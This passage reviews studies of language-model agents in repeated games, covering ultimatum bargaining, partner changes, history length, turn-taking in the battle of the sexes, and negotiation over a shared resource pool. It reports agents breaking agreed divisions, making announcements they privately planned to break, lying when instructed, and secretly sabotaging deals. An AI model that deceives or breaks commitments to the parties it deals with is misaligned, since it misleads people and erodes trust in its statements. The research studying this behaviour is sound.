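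The ultimatum game offers more evidence, since a responder who rejects a low offer gives up tokens. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) reviews earlier studies and concludes that models, like people, tend to reject low offers unless the prompt tells them to act as pure maximisers, though this varies by model and prompt.

In *Modeling Earth-Scale Human-Like Societies with One Billion Agents*, Guan, He and colleagues (2025) had 300 pairs of agents play the game for ten rounds. The agents imitated people whose profiles came from the World Values Survey, an international opinion survey, so the results show how models portray human bargainers as much as how the models themselves bargain. The average offer fell from 40.0 tokens out of 100 in the first round to 26.9 in the tenth. The rejection rate rose through the middle of the game to a peak of 19.0 per cent in round seven, then fell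 to about 2 per cent by the end.

The fall in rejections at the end would be expected if responders reject offers to get better ones later. A responder that turns down 27 tokens in round seven gains overall only if this raises the three remaining offers by more than 9 tokens each on average. In round ten it cannot gain by rejecting, because no offers remain. A responder that rejected offers only because the shares were unequal would have no reason to stop in the last round, when the average offer was about a third lower than at the start.

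Proposers could also have produced this pattern by learning how little each responder would accept. The averages fit either explanation. Either way, proposers went from keeping 60 tokens in the first round to about 73 in the last, when almost no responders refused.

An older experiment shows the same drift on a small scale. Sreedhar and Chilton (2024), in *Simulating Human Strategic Behavior*, ran five-round ultimatum games over one dollar between GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 agents told to be greedy or fair. In one game between two fair agents, the proposer offered 50 cents three times, then 40 cents twice, and the responder accepted every offer. The proposer had planned from the start to consider a lower offer if the responder kept accepting.

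Sreedhar and Chilton judged 87.5 per cent of the GPT-4 games consistent with human play. To meet their standard, proposers had to raise their offers after a rejection, and receivers had to soften if no offer had succeeded. One strategy they quote, written for a greedy receiver, rejects offers under 40 cents at first and lowers the threshold to 15 cents in the final round.

The last round should therefore make a selfish player harsher in a prisoner's dilemma, where it defects, and softer as the responder in an ultimatum game, where it accepts any offer. If Gemini 3 Pro defects in round ten because it has worked out the payoffs, it should also be among the models most willing to accept a low offer in the last round of an ultimatum game. Opus 4.6 might still reject a low offer if it follows a rule of reciprocating. The published choices from the tournament's ultimatum game could settle the question,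 but the paper doesn't report rejection rates by round.

### Changing partners

Resistance usually benefits an agent only in later rounds with the same partner. If an agent meets each partner only once, T is 1, and it has no later rounds in which to recover the 40 tokens it loses in a clash. The partner's later opponents may benefit if it learns to demand less, but the agent that resisted does not. Resistance could still be worthwhile if future partners saw the agent's record and demanded less because of it.

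Tewolde and colleagues tested both arrangements in four cooperation games: the prisoner's dilemma, a public goods game, a trust game and the traveller's dilemma, in which players name prices and gain by slightly undercutting each other. Six model configurations played in every combination, each instructed to maximise its own points. After each round the game continued with probability 0.8, and agents saw the last three rounds. The researchers scaled payoffs so that 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates.

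| Arrangement | Average score |
|---|---|
| Single round | 0.072 |
| Repeated play with the same partner | 0.587 |
| New partner each round, with that partner's record | 0.321 |
| New partner each round, with the records of its past partners too | 0.227 |

With repetition, agents recovered more than half of the possible gain, but they lost much of it again when they changed partners. The extra information in the last arrangement lowered the score. It should have helped, because a bare record doesn't show whether an agent defected out of greed or to punish a defector.

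Models defected in 80 to 100 per cent of cases against a partner that had defected in its previous round, much as they do in repeated play. Surprisingly, when partners changed, models cooperated less with a partner that had just cooperated than with one that had no record. Models therefore had little reason to build a good reputation.

The researchers also simulated a population in which better-scoring models become more common over time. Under repetition with a fixed partner, the average score rose from 0.587 to 0.992. The models did not change, but the weaker reciprocators became rare, and the remaining models cooperated almost perfectly with each other. Part of the original shortfall therefore came from the mix of models.

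These results suggest that two agents who have settled on a 50/50 split in a demand game could not rely on keeping that convention with new partners, even if everyone could see their record. But an exact division can last without a threat, so conventions about shares may survive a change of partner better than cooperation does.

### Cutting the history short

An agent can retaliate only for moves that appear in its prompt. Shortening the history might therefore reduce retaliation, but it might also remove the reason to trust a partner. Tewolde and colleagues found that showing agents two, three or four past rounds of the prisoner's dilemma made little difference to how they played with a fixed partner.

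The number of past rounds that models can see matters a good deal when it varies over a wide range. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) ran games of up to 500 rounds between copies of seven open models, most of them small by current standards, and varied the visible history from 0 to 80 rounds. With no history, the models mostly defected. Cooperation was usually highest when they could see five rounds or fewer. Longer histories reduced cooperation in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game, and it stayed at 95 per cent or above in the other ten. In the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 92.1 per cent of the time with two rounds visible and 20.6 per cent with 80.

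A stray defection provokes a retaliation, and with a two-round window both soon drop out of the prompt. An 80-round window keeps them there much longer, and they can trigger further defections. To check that the content of the history caused this rather than its length, Liu and colleagues replaced the real history with an invented record of cooperation of the same length, and cooperation largely recovered. Cooperation also held up better in many cases when the models answered without reasoning first. In a ten-round game the history never exceeds nine rounds, so the worst of this decline would not have time to develop.

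In *Strategic Amnesia in LLM Agents playing the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Monoli, Sciangula and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o mini, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Gemini 3 Flash play 20 rounds against a program that always defected. After 14 rounds, they deleted the program's defections from the record, cut the record to the last three or the last seven rounds, or left it unchanged.

The control group does not support the study's conclusion that erasing parts of the game history deepens the collapse of cooperation. In the last six rounds, cooperation fell by 5.4 percentage points with the history intact, 5.1 with defections deleted, 4.4 with only three rounds kept and 7.0 with seven kept. Half of the games gave the models no history, so there was nothing to cut. In the other half, cooperation fell by 10.0 points in the control group and by less in all three altered groups.

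The models that could see the history had stopped cooperating long before the cut. In the control group, their cooperation rate fell from 100 per cent in the first round to 4 per cent in the second, after a single defection. The program kept defecting after round 14, so a model that forgot the past and tried cooperating again would have earned nothing and seen a new defection in its history one round later. A test of whether a shorter memory helps models forgive would need a partner that starts cooperating when the old record disappears.

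## Taking turns and other unequal conventions

Two players who expect each other to reason alike can both demand 50 tokens when there are 100 to divide, but many prizes can't be split evenly. If two firms' agents compete for a single delivery slot, only one firm can have it. Other prizes can be split, but wastefully, as when two agents share a machine that takes an hour to set up for each user. In such cases the two sides do better if one takes the prize and the other yields, and they can still gain equally over time by alternating between rounds.

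### Ten points or seven

Economists study this problem with a game called the battle of the sexes. It is named after a story about a couple who want to spend the evening together, but one prefers football and the other ballet. In the version that Akata and colleagues used, each player picks football or ballet without seeing the other's choice. If both pick football, player 1 gets 10 points and player 2 gets 7. If both pick ballet, these scores are reversed. If they pick differently, both get nothing.

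Both kinds of match are equilibria of a single round, since a player who switches alone drops to 0. In a third equilibrium, both players choose at random. Suppose player 2 picks ballet, its favourite, with probability q. Player 1 then averages 10(1 − q) from football and 7q from ballet. Player 1 is willing to randomise only if these are equal, so q = 10/17, or about 59 per cent. By the same reasoning, player 1 picks football with probability 10/17.

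Each player then earns an average of 70/17, or about 4.1 points a round. They match in only 48 per cent of rounds, while in 35 per cent both insist on their own favourite and in 17 per cent both give way. Even a player who always gives way to a stubborn partner earns 7 points a round. Taking turns gives each player an average of 8.5.

| Pattern over ten rounds | Player 1's total | Player 2's total | Efficiency |
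|---|---|---|---|
| Taking turns | 85 | 85 | 100% |
| Football every round | 100 | 70 | 100% |
| Random equilibrium (average) | 41 | 41 | 48% |
| Both insist every round | 0 | 0 | 0% |

Taking turns needs no threat, because a player who insists on their own preference when it is the partner's turn gets 0 instead of 7, even in the last round. Getting started is harder, because the players must agree on who goes first. Tit-for-tat, which copies the partner's last move, does not help. If player 1 picks football and player 2 picks ballet, they swap choices every round and never match.

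A player stuck with 7 points a round may have reason to resist. Insisting for one round loses the player 7 points, but taking turns afterwards earns an average of 1.5 more points a round. If the partner starts taking turns after a single clash, the player recovers the loss in about five further rounds.

### GPT-4 and a partner that took turns

Akata and colleagues tested five models that are now outdated: GPT-4, Claude 2, Llama 2 70B and two older OpenAI models, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003. They set the temperature to 0. They also asked for a one-token answer, so the models could not reason in writing before choosing. The models played one another and simple programs, including one that alternated between the two options, starting with the one its partner preferred.

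As player 1 against this alternating program, GPT-4 picked its own favourite in all ten rounds. It matched the program in five and earned 50 points instead of a possible 85. The program's pattern is fixed, so GPT-4 could not have gained anything by holding out for its favourite. New labels, a different order of options and new cover stories made no difference. When the researchers gradually changed the payoffs to favour the other option, GPT-4 switched to picking that one every time.

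GPT-4 could recognise the pattern. When asked to predict the program's next move, it was correct from round five onwards, and from round three when the prompt presented it as an observer of someone else's game. When the researchers had it predict the program's move before each of its own choices, GPT-4 began taking turns in round five.

The table shows how often the two players matched, including when a model played its own copy.

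| Model | As player 1, with the alternating program | As player 2, with the alternating program | With its own copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| text-davinci-002 | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| text-davinci-003 | 50% | 50% | 20% |
| Claude 2 | 60% | 30% | 50% |
| GPT-4 | 50% | 50% | 60% |
| GPT-4, predicting first | 80% | 30% | 100% |

Predicting first helped GPT-4 as player 1, but as player 2 it matched less often than without the prediction. Each figure appears to come from a single ten-round game, so neither difference is strong evidence. In a separate experiment with 195 people, which gives better support for the method, participants matched more often and scored more with the version of GPT-4 that predicted first.

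The perfect scores in the last column come from pairs that always chose football, not from turn-taking. Llama 2 and text-davinci-002 picked football whichever player they were, so their copies always matched and player 1 always got the 10. GPT-4 with prediction also settled on football in every round with its copy. These pairs reached an unequal convention worth 100 points to one side and 70 to the other. Two copies of the alternating program never matched, because each started by offering the other its favourite and then both switched at the same time.

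Newer models have played the same game, but the published results do not show whether they take turns. Affonso included it in the 25-model tournament, along with an alternating program and a version with the payoffs swapped. The paper gives only each model's coordination rate, which ranges from 62 to 85 per cent and is pooled over six games. One of these games is matching pennies, in which one player wins when the choices differ.

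### Why copies collide

Copies of a model that receive the same prompt choose with the same probabilities, which helps them make the same choice but makes it harder for them to make different ones. Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026) prove in *Theory of Scene* that if two such copies choose independently among K options, they pick different ones with probability at most 1 − 1/K. With two options the limit is one half, however capable the model is.

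This limit applies to the battle of the sexes when a model treats its options as insisting or giving way, because the copies match only if one insists and the other gives way. If both copies insist with probability p, each earns 17p(1 − p) points a round on average. This average is highest at p = 1/2, where each earns 4.25 points.

Knowing that the partner is a copy therefore adds very little on its own. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) analyses players who give weight b to the possibility that the partner will do whatever they do, and weight 1 − b to the possibility that its behaviour is fixed. Applied to payoffs of 10 and 7, its formula says that each player insists with probability (10 + 7b)/(17(1 + b)), which falls from 10/17 when b is 0 to 1/2 when b is 1. Average earnings rise only from 4.12 to 4.25, half of what the players would get by taking turns.

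In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had copies of the same model play each other in about 53,000 single-round games, using 13 models. They told each copy that the other players were the same model, and allowed no messages. They scored the two-player games from −1, the worst joint outcome, to 1, the best. A score of 0 means the copies did as well as in the worst equilibrium where both follow the same strategy.

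Most models did well when the copies had to make the same choice. In anti-coordination games, where both players gain by choosing differently, Gemma 3 12B, Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 4B all scored below −0.5, so their copies usually made the same choice. In the battle of the sexes, Gemma 4 e4B scored −0.88, so its copies almost always made different choices.

The two strongest models largely avoided the problem. Gemini 3.5 Flash reached the best joint outcome in five of the seven kinds of game. GPT-5.6 Luna scored between 0.47 and 0.60 in the battle of the sexes and two other kinds, but at least 0.86 in the remaining four, including anti-coordination. Copies that choose with the same probabilities cannot average above 0 in a plain anti-coordination game, because 0 is the baseline score for choosing evenly at random. So the copies of GPT-5.6 Luna must have responded to something that differed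 between their prompts.

The players' numbers are the most obvious possible explanation for the high scores. Sinishaw and colleagues attribute the weaker models' failures to the lack of a player number to break the tie, but they also describe querying the copies as Player 1 and Player 2. If the prompts showed those numbers, the copies could have coordinated by following a rule such as "player 1 takes the first option".

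### Being told that the partner is a copy

Every model in that experiment was told it faced a copy of itself, so the results do not show whether this information affected its choices. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) compared prompts with and without this information. It asked 16 models and 301 people to name things such as a city, a colour or a month. One group had no reason to match or differ, a second was rewarded for matching a partner's answer, and a third was rewarded for giving a different answer.

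| Goal | Two people agree | Two copies of a model agree | Two models agree, averaged over all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14% | 58% | 36% |
| Match | 31% | 72% | 52% |
| Differ | 4% | 27% | 8% |

When the goal was to differ, the models usually reasoned correctly that they should pick something obscure, but their copies often picked the same obscure thing. When told that the partner was an identical copy, the models mentioned random choice more often in their written reasoning, but their answers barely changed, and agreement fell by only two percentage points.

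The same information can also make coordination worse. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) used a game in which one agent sees a cat or a dog and its partner has to guess which. The first agent can signal for free by turning a light on or off, or give up 5 points to show its partner the animal. The pair gains 10 points for a correct guess and loses 10 for a wrong one. Because "on" could mean either animal, agents with no prior agreement do best if the first agent shows the animal.

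GPT-5.2 paid about 75 per cent of the time. After the researchers told it that its partner was an identical instance, it paid only about 5 per cent of the time and otherwise turned the light on, whether it saw a cat or a dog. The agents shared no natural code with their copies, but they behaved as if they did.

Newer models do not reliably do better in the basic game. GPT-5.6 Sol paid far less often than GPT-5.2, while Claude Opus 5 paid more often when it reasoned longer.

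### What can break the tie

A role such as "player 1" can break the tie if both agents connect it to the same rule. Yuan and colleagues gave two copies of Qwen3.5-35B ten steps to collect eight targets, where a target counted only if exactly one agent chose it. At temperature 0 the copies never finished, even when the prompts called one agent Leader and the other Follower. The labels distinguished the agents but did not assign them targets. After each collision, both agents changed their choice in the same way and collided again.

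The researchers then told the agents to infer from the scene how to divide the work and to take the part that fitted their role. At a temperature of 0.7, pairs with this instruction finished 99.3 per cent of games, compared with 40.7 per cent for pairs that had the same labels and reasoned in the ordinary way. Agents that predicted their partner's choice and responded to it finished 72.7 per cent. Their predictions were right only about 30 per cent of the time, because the partner was also predicting and adjusting. GPT-4 had an easier task with the alternating program, because the program did not react to anything.

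In the battle of the sexes, the agents could take turns by choosing player 1's favourite in odd rounds and player 2's in even rounds. But both agents have to arrive at this rule, and the reverse order would work just as well.

The order of moves can also assign roles. If player 2 sees player 1's choice before making its own, player 2 should match it, so player 1 can safely pick its favourite. If the players alternate who moves first, they take turns getting their favourite. Akata and colleagues and Sinishaw and colleagues had the players choose simultaneously, so their results do not show how well models would use the order of moves. *Randomness is sometimes necessary for coordination* (2026) argues that identical agents cannot establish an order without making random choices.

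The names of the options help agents coordinate if both read them the same way. When Hayler and colleagues had models write complete strategies as computer code, independently written programs coordinated almost perfectly in one game by pairing letters with numbers in order, A with 1 and C with 2. The same approach failed in the cat and dog game. Some programs put "cat" before "dog" and "on" before "off", and matched "cat" with "on", while others treated "off" as 0 and matched it with "cat". Alphabetical order also depends on the language, and in German the word for dog comes before the word for cat.

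Language also affects the battle of the sexes. *Strategic Communication and Language Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Coordination* (2025) ran the game in Arabic, English and Vietnamese, and results varied much more by model and language than they did in the prisoner's dilemma.

Hayler and colleagues suggest telling agents to reject any plan that depends on an arbitrary convention or a role assignment that could be flipped. This works in the cat and dog game, where the agents can give up the 5 points instead. The battle of the sexes has no such safe option, and taking turns always depends on an arbitrary choice of who goes first. The researchers found that their instruction could stop agents from forming conventions during play.

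Players can use earlier outcomes to break the tie once those outcomes are unequal. After a match, one player has 10 points and the other has 7, so they can follow the rule that whoever got 7 gets its favourite next. After a miss, both have 0 and the history looks the same to each player. In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2025), groups of ten agents made guesses that together determined the outcome. Agents running Qwen3 often correctly noted in their reasoning that the group was oscillating, but they could not work out how the others would adjust and got stuck.

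Random choice can produce the first unequal outcome. Suppose two copies each insist with probability one half until their choices match, and then take turns. On average they lose one round, so over ten rounds each can expect about 76.5 points, compared with 85 if they had agreed in advance.

Models are poor at choosing randomly, however. When Ballestero and colleagues asked them to list up to 100 answers and pick one at random, two copies still agreed 12 per cent of the time, less than half the rate when the models simply tried to differ. Raising the temperature also reduced agreement, even when the goal was to match. Two agents trying to take turns need randomness only until their first match, after which any random choice risks a miss. A developer could instead have an ordinary program toss a coin for each agent until the history shows a match.

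## Talking before the demands are made

Two agents that want to take turns could agree by message on who goes first. Such messages are cheap talk, since they bind nobody, but they can still be credible in a demand game because an exact division such as 60/40 is already an equilibrium. A promise to cooperate in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma is not credible in this way, because mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium.

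In *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard*, Yao, Zou and Hawkins (2026) studied talk in a game similar to a demand game. Messages prevented more than half of the clashes, but many pairs still clashed or settled for a poor division, sometimes just after agreeing on a better one.

### A shared pool and private projects

In each round, two agents buy from a pool of 10 wood, 10 stone and 6 gold. Wood costs 1 per unit, stone 1.5 and gold 3. Each agent has a budget of 18 and may buy at most two of the three materials. Unspent money is worth nothing. Each agent earns points from three private projects, which it can run as often as its purchases allow.

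Each agent can send up to five messages before both submit their purchases simultaneously. If together they claim more of any material than the pool holds, the round is a clash and both get nothing. Afterwards each agent sees what the other bought, but not what it earned. A game lasts four rounds, and each agent is prompted to maximise its own total.

One of the scenarios gave the agents these projects:

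| Project | Agent 1 | Agent 2 |
|---|---|---|
| a | 3 stone: 9 points | 3 gold: 1 point |
| b | 3 stone and 2 gold: 4 points | 3 stone and 1 wood: 9 points |
| c | 2 gold and 1 wood: 1 point | 2 stone: 4 points |

Either agent, with the pool to itself, would use nine stone to run its best project three times and earn 27 points. The two agents share only enough stone for three such runs. The most they can earn jointly is 29 points, when one agent uses nine stone to earn 27 and the other earns 2 without stone.

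The researchers measure conflict by the ratio M/C, where M is the highest joint reward and C is the sum of the most each agent could earn individually. At a ratio of 1, both agents can earn their individual maximum in the same round. Here the ratio is 29/(27 + 27), or 0.54. In the 100-token demand game it is 0.5, because 100 tokens is both the most either player can take and the most they can take together.

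The agents don't know the ratio, so they have to talk to find out how far their interests conflict. This takes at least three messages: one agent describes its projects, the other proposes a division that suits both, and the first confirms it.

Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash, all since superseded, played in all six pairings, including with their own copies. The researchers set M/C near 0.5, 0.8 or 1, kept the projects fixed or changed them every round, and kept the same partner or simulated a new one each round. To simulate a new partner, they wiped one agent's context after each round and told the agents that they faced a different opponent every time. Each pairing played ten games in each of the 12 conditions, for a total of 720 games and 2,880 rounds. Every model had already shown that it could solve each scenario when it saw both agents' projects.

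### What the messages achieved

For comparison, copies of each model also played without any messages. The table averages the three models' self-play results.

| M/C | Clashes, silent | Clashes, with talk | Efficiency, silent | Efficiency, with talk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 78.2% | 30.5% | 18.0% | 63.2% |
| 0.8 | 67.0% | 18.8% | 29.0% | 75.3% |
| 1.0 | 38.5% | 8.8% | 56.8% | 87.2% |

Most of this gain came from avoiding clashes. Because a clash yields nothing, dividing efficiency by the share of rounds without a clash gives the efficiency of those rounds alone. Under strong conflict, this efficiency was about 83 per cent in silence and 91 per cent with talk. Silent pairs divided the pool fairly well when their claims happened to fit, but they had no way to find out what their partner was about to claim.

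Across all six pairings, agents that could talk still clashed in 24.7 per cent of the high-conflict rounds and 6.9 per cent of the fully compatible ones. Under strong conflict, the pairings differed widely:

| Pair, at M/C 0.5 | Clashes | Efficiency | Rounds with the best joint result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini and its copy | 22.7% | 68.2% | 38.4% |
| Sonnet 4.5 and its copy | 30.0% | 63.7% | 27.5% |
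| Qwen 3.5 and its copy | 38.8% | 56.8% | 32.5% |
| Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 mini | 10.6% | 79.8% | 34.4% |
| GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3.5 | 16.9% | 74.0% | 31.9% |
| Qwen 3.5 and Sonnet 4.5 | 29.4% | 63.8% | 21.9% |

Each mixed pair did at least as well as either of its models in self-play. Yao, Zou and Hawkins suggest that differences in behaviour help when goals conflict. If so, the differences help by preventing clashes. In rounds without a clash, all six pairs obtained between 88 and 93 per cent of the maximum, and mixed pairs did not find the best joint result more often overall. The advantage also faded as conflict fell. At a ratio of 0.8, GPT-5 mini reached 85.6 per cent efficiency with a copy of itself but 77.4 per cent with Qwen.

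Extra text in a prompt can change a model's choices by itself, so comparing talk with silence cannot show that the content of the messages mattered. Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026), in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, separated the effect of content from the effect of extra text in four small open models, which played ten-round games with two options, including the prisoner's dilemma. Agents that exchanged one sentence before each move changed their choice between rounds 18.9 per cent of the time, compared with 63.8 per cent in silence, and they earned more. The researchers then replaced the partner's message with irrelevant text and recalculated how likely the model was to switch. The irrelevant text had a little over half the effect of the real message on Qwen 2.5 7B, and about the same effect as the real message on Falcon 3 7B.

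Irrelevant text is a less plausible explanation for the results in the shared-pool game. It might make an agent's claims steadier, but the agent could not learn from it how much stone its partner wants.

Messages can also help agents resume cooperating after a round in which both defect. Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026), in *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games*, had copies of Gemma 3 12B play a prisoner's dilemma in which a program randomly reversed a tenth of all moves. Without messages, agents told only to maximise their payoff returned to cooperation after 9 per cent of mutual defections. With messages, they did so after 22 per cent, since an agent could say what it meant to do next. Agents told to deceive broke 84 per cent of the promises they made in their messages.

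### Starting without shared history

Yao, Zou and Hawkins attribute the remaining losses to four kinds of failure. The first is that the agents have no shared history in round one, so neither knows what its partner needs, and they do not always find out by talking.

In one opening round, both agents had a project called project_c. One said it required two stone, and the other said it required five gold and one wood. Each was reading its own list correctly but treated the other's description as an error, so they never reached a workable division. The rules state that the two sides have different projects, but the shared names made the mistake easy to make.

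An exchange in the third round of another game went better. One agent misunderstood its partner's requirements and proposed a plan based on that mistake. The partner corrected the mistake and worked out new quantities, the first agent accepted them, and the pair reached the best joint result.

Pairs reached the best joint result at least once in 81.7 per cent of games, and pairs with a stable partner first did so after 1.6 rounds on average. Wiping one agent's context lowered the share of rounds with the best joint result by 6.3 percentage points for GPT-5 mini and 7.7 points for Qwen, averaged over the three levels of conflict.

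Sonnet did slightly better with changing partners. The researchers note that it usually used all five of its messages, while the other two models often submitted a purchase early. But longer conversations don't reliably help. Sonnet's copies clashed more often than GPT-5 mini's at every level of conflict. *MT-PingEval* (Eisenstein, Huot and colleagues, 2026) fixed the total length of conversations in collaborative games and varied the number of turns. Models generally did no better with more turns and often did worse, partly because they spent words on apologies and uncritical agreement.

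### Early proposals that stick

An agent sometimes proposes a full division in its first message, before either side has described its projects. In the first round of games with fixed projects, partners followed 20.4 per cent of these proposals exactly, and about two in five of those led to less than the best joint result. Over all rounds, Sonnet accepted 44 per cent of proposals, Qwen 32 per cent and GPT-5 mini 21 per cent.

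The resulting division tends to persist. When the projects stayed the same, pairs repeated their exact purchases after 55.1 per cent of rounds without a clash, but after only 0.6 per cent of clashes. They seem to have treated any round without a clash as a success. The feedback encourages this. Agents read that the round is annulled after a clash, but after a poor division they see the purchases and their own reward, with no hint that a better division existed.

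The same pull towards the first number appears when agents bargain by offers. *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?* (Takenami, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a case in which a GPT-4o seller opened at $2,550 for an apartment and settled with a GPT-4o buyer at $2,150. When the seller opened at $2,850, they settled at $2,400. Buyers who faced a high opening offer were more satisfied in 32 of 50 cases, despite paying more. As the buyer, OpenAI's reasoning model o1 got a lower price than GPT-4o in 35 of 50 cases.

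Reasoning has not removed anchoring. *The Illusion of Rationality* (2025) reports strong anchoring in 100 self-play price negotiations between newer frontier models, at temperatures 0 and 1. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a study of supply contracts, the strength of anchoring varied by contract term. When the buyer made the first offer, final payments stayed closer to their opening figures than final quantities did.

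Some agents hardly compare offers. In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), a simulated market, shopping agents chose the first proposal they received between 60 and 100 per cent of the time, depending on the model and the product. An agent that did the same when bargaining over a shared pool would give its partner a strong incentive to speak first.

### Equal splits that cost both sides

In the final round of one game, two agents each wanted more than half of the stone. The first proposed six for itself and four for its partner. The partner asked for the reverse, explaining that six stone and a little wood would let it run project_b twice for 18 points. The first then suggested five each, and the partner agreed.

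The partner's figures match agent 2 in the example scenario. If the first agent had agent 1's projects, the possible divisions were worth the following:

| Stone (agent 1/agent 2) | Agent 1's points | Agent 2's points | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5/5 | 9 | 13 | 22 |
| 6/4 | 18 | 9 | 27 |
| 4/6 | 9 | 18 | 27 |
| 9/1 | 27 | 2 | 29 |

Agent 1 could have granted its partner's request without losing any points, because a fifth stone is useless to it. Because they compromised instead, agent 2 got five fewer points. In an earlier round, the pair could also have agreed to alternate between 6/4 and 4/6. Each would then have earned 27 points over two rounds, compared with 18 and 26 from splitting the stone equally both times.

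Agents rarely took turns in this way. With fixed projects, the higher earner changed from one round to the next only 16.3 per cent of the time, and 2.2 per cent of games alternated through all four rounds. The agents could easily have settled who would go first by talking, which silent players in the battle of the sexes cannot do, but they seldom did.

Equal splits explain only a small part of the lost value, however. Both agents claimed the same amount of some material in 12.5 per cent of rounds, and about half of those rounds still reached the best joint result. The rest made up 6.1 per cent of all rounds, or roughly one in eight of the rounds that fell short of that result. Sonnet made equal splits most often and GPT-5 mini least often.

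Agents can agree on inefficient deals even without a preference for equality. In *From Chats to Markets* (2026), a study of 160 trading tasks, agents reached deals easily, but Claude came close to the highest joint value only 21.2 per cent of the time and GPT-5.4 14.5 per cent. Many of Claude's efficient deals were lopsided.

### Agreements that fail at the last step

Some pairs agreed on a good division and then clashed anyway. In one game with the projects from the example, Qwen proposed taking six stone and a little gold, leaving four stone and the wood for Sonnet. Sonnet checked that the stone added up to ten, accepted, and submitted its purchase. If Qwen had kept to its proposal, it would have earned 18 points and Sonnet 9.

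When the prompt asked for a final purchase, Qwen recalculated how best to spend its budget. It saw that nine stone would be worth 27 points and claimed all ten. In its reasoning, Qwen noted that Sonnet was buying wood and stone, but concluded that Sonnet could still get them. The two agents' claims came to 14 stone, and both got nothing.

A second pair agreed that one agent would take two stone and eight wood, and the other eight stone and two wood. This would have given each of them 9 points, one point short of the joint maximum. After its partner had submitted, the agent that had proposed the division bought ten wood, hoping to run its best project twice. In its reasoning, the agent recalled that the partner would take stone "as discussed" but overlooked the partner's two wood. The researchers call this proposer amnesia and describe the reasoning as containing no reference to the agreement,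 which the words "as discussed" contradict.

Greed alone does not explain these cases, because the partner had already committed to the agreed amount and claiming more could only produce a clash. An agent that remembered the agreement and cared only about its own points would have kept it.

Other broken announcements look more deliberate. In one game, an agent wrote privately that its partner had lied in the previous round. It then told the partner that it was leaning towards fiber, but bought none. *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared private plans with public announcements in six other games and found that most deviations from the announcements were already in the private plans. It also found that some models treat an announcement as binding while others do not, so two different models may disagree about whether they have an agreement.

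To estimate how common the problem was, Yao, Zou and Hawkins had other language models label every round. The models marked a broken public commitment in 41.7 per cent of clashes and 7.4 per cent of rounds with the best joint result. This label agreed reasonably well but far from perfectly with human judgements on 40 rounds, and it does not separate forgetting from deceit.

### When a stable partner makes things worse

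A shared history helped GPT-5 mini at every level of conflict, but its effect on Qwen depended on the game. Under strong conflict, copies of Qwen reached the best joint result in 40 per cent of rounds with a stable partner and 25 per cent with a changing one. When their goals were fully compatible, they reached it in 38 per cent of rounds with a stable partner and 50 per cent with a changing one.

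The likely reason is that the agents anchor on earlier allocations. In the fully compatible games, the researchers examined the cases where a Qwen pair had avoided a clash but could still have improved its allocation. Pairs with a stable partner repeated the allocation in 31 of 51 cases (61%). When one agent's context was wiped, forcing the pair to negotiate again, they repeated it in 5 of 24 (21%). The contrast is less certain than these percentages suggest, because a pair that never changes its opening division can supply several cases, so the cases are not independent.

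This trap differs from the loss of cooperation that Liu and colleagues found with long histories, where old defections kept provoking new ones. In this trap, nothing has gone visibly wrong, but agents that see a tolerable result in the record are less inclined to look for a better one. In both cases, how the agent uses the record matters as much as its length. Liu and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on reasoning from a public goods game that looked ahead to long-term benefits. With 80 rounds of history visible, its cooperation in a trust game it had not been trained on rose from 34.8 to 100 per cent.

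### Showing both agents everyone's projects

If pairs failed only because the agents did not know each other's needs, sharing those needs should solve the problem. Yao, Zou and Hawkins tested this by putting both agents' project specifications in the prompt before any talk began. They ran 120 games between Qwen and GPT-5 mini. They describe this as the weakest mixed pair under strong conflict, although their results show that Qwen and Sonnet did worse.

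| Measure | Projects private | Projects shown |
|---|---|---|
| Clashes | 12.3% | 8.1% |
| Efficiency | 79.6% | 85.3% |
| Rounds with the best joint result | 52.9% | 50.0% |
| Wasteful equal splits | 5.0% | 1.7% |
| Improvable allocations repeated | 23.1% | 46.7% |
| Rounds with a broken commitment | 14.8% | 13.8% |

Agents almost stopped making wasteful equal splits once they could see that their needs differed. But they repeated improvable allocations twice as often as before and broke commitments about as often. Not knowing the partner's needs therefore cannot fully explain the poor coordination.

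The researchers go further and argue that the main bottleneck is forming a joint plan and carrying it out. The high-conflict games are weak evidence for this. In the example scenario, the best joint result gives one agent 27 points and the other 2, and an agent told to maximise its own total has no reason to accept 2 unless it expects to get the larger share later. The prompts may also have left out information the agents needed. In a smaller run of 12 games, the researchers also revealed each agent's reward function, and the pairs reached the best joint result in 64.6 per cent of rounds.

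The fully compatible games support the claim better. Neither agent had to make a sacrifice, because both could earn their individual maximum. Showing them the projects still did not help: they reached the best joint result in 64.4 per cent of rounds, compared with 69.4 per cent when the projects were private.

With the projects shown, having a stable partner still had both benefits and drawbacks. Under strong conflict, stable pairs clashed in 3.8 per cent of rounds, compared with 18.8 per cent for changing pairs, and their efficiency was 89.0 per cent against 73.5. But changing pairs found the best joint result more often at every level of conflict. A shared history helped the agents avoid clashes but also led them to settle too early.

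Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, found a similar gap between having information and using it. Five agents negotiated a series of projects while one of them secretly tried to prevent any deal. After each negotiation, the agents rated how much they trusted one another, and only these ratings carried over to the next. The agents identified the saboteur within a few negotiations, but they did not reach significantly more deals until the prompt explained how to use the ratings, which raised agreement rates by up to 23 percentage points.

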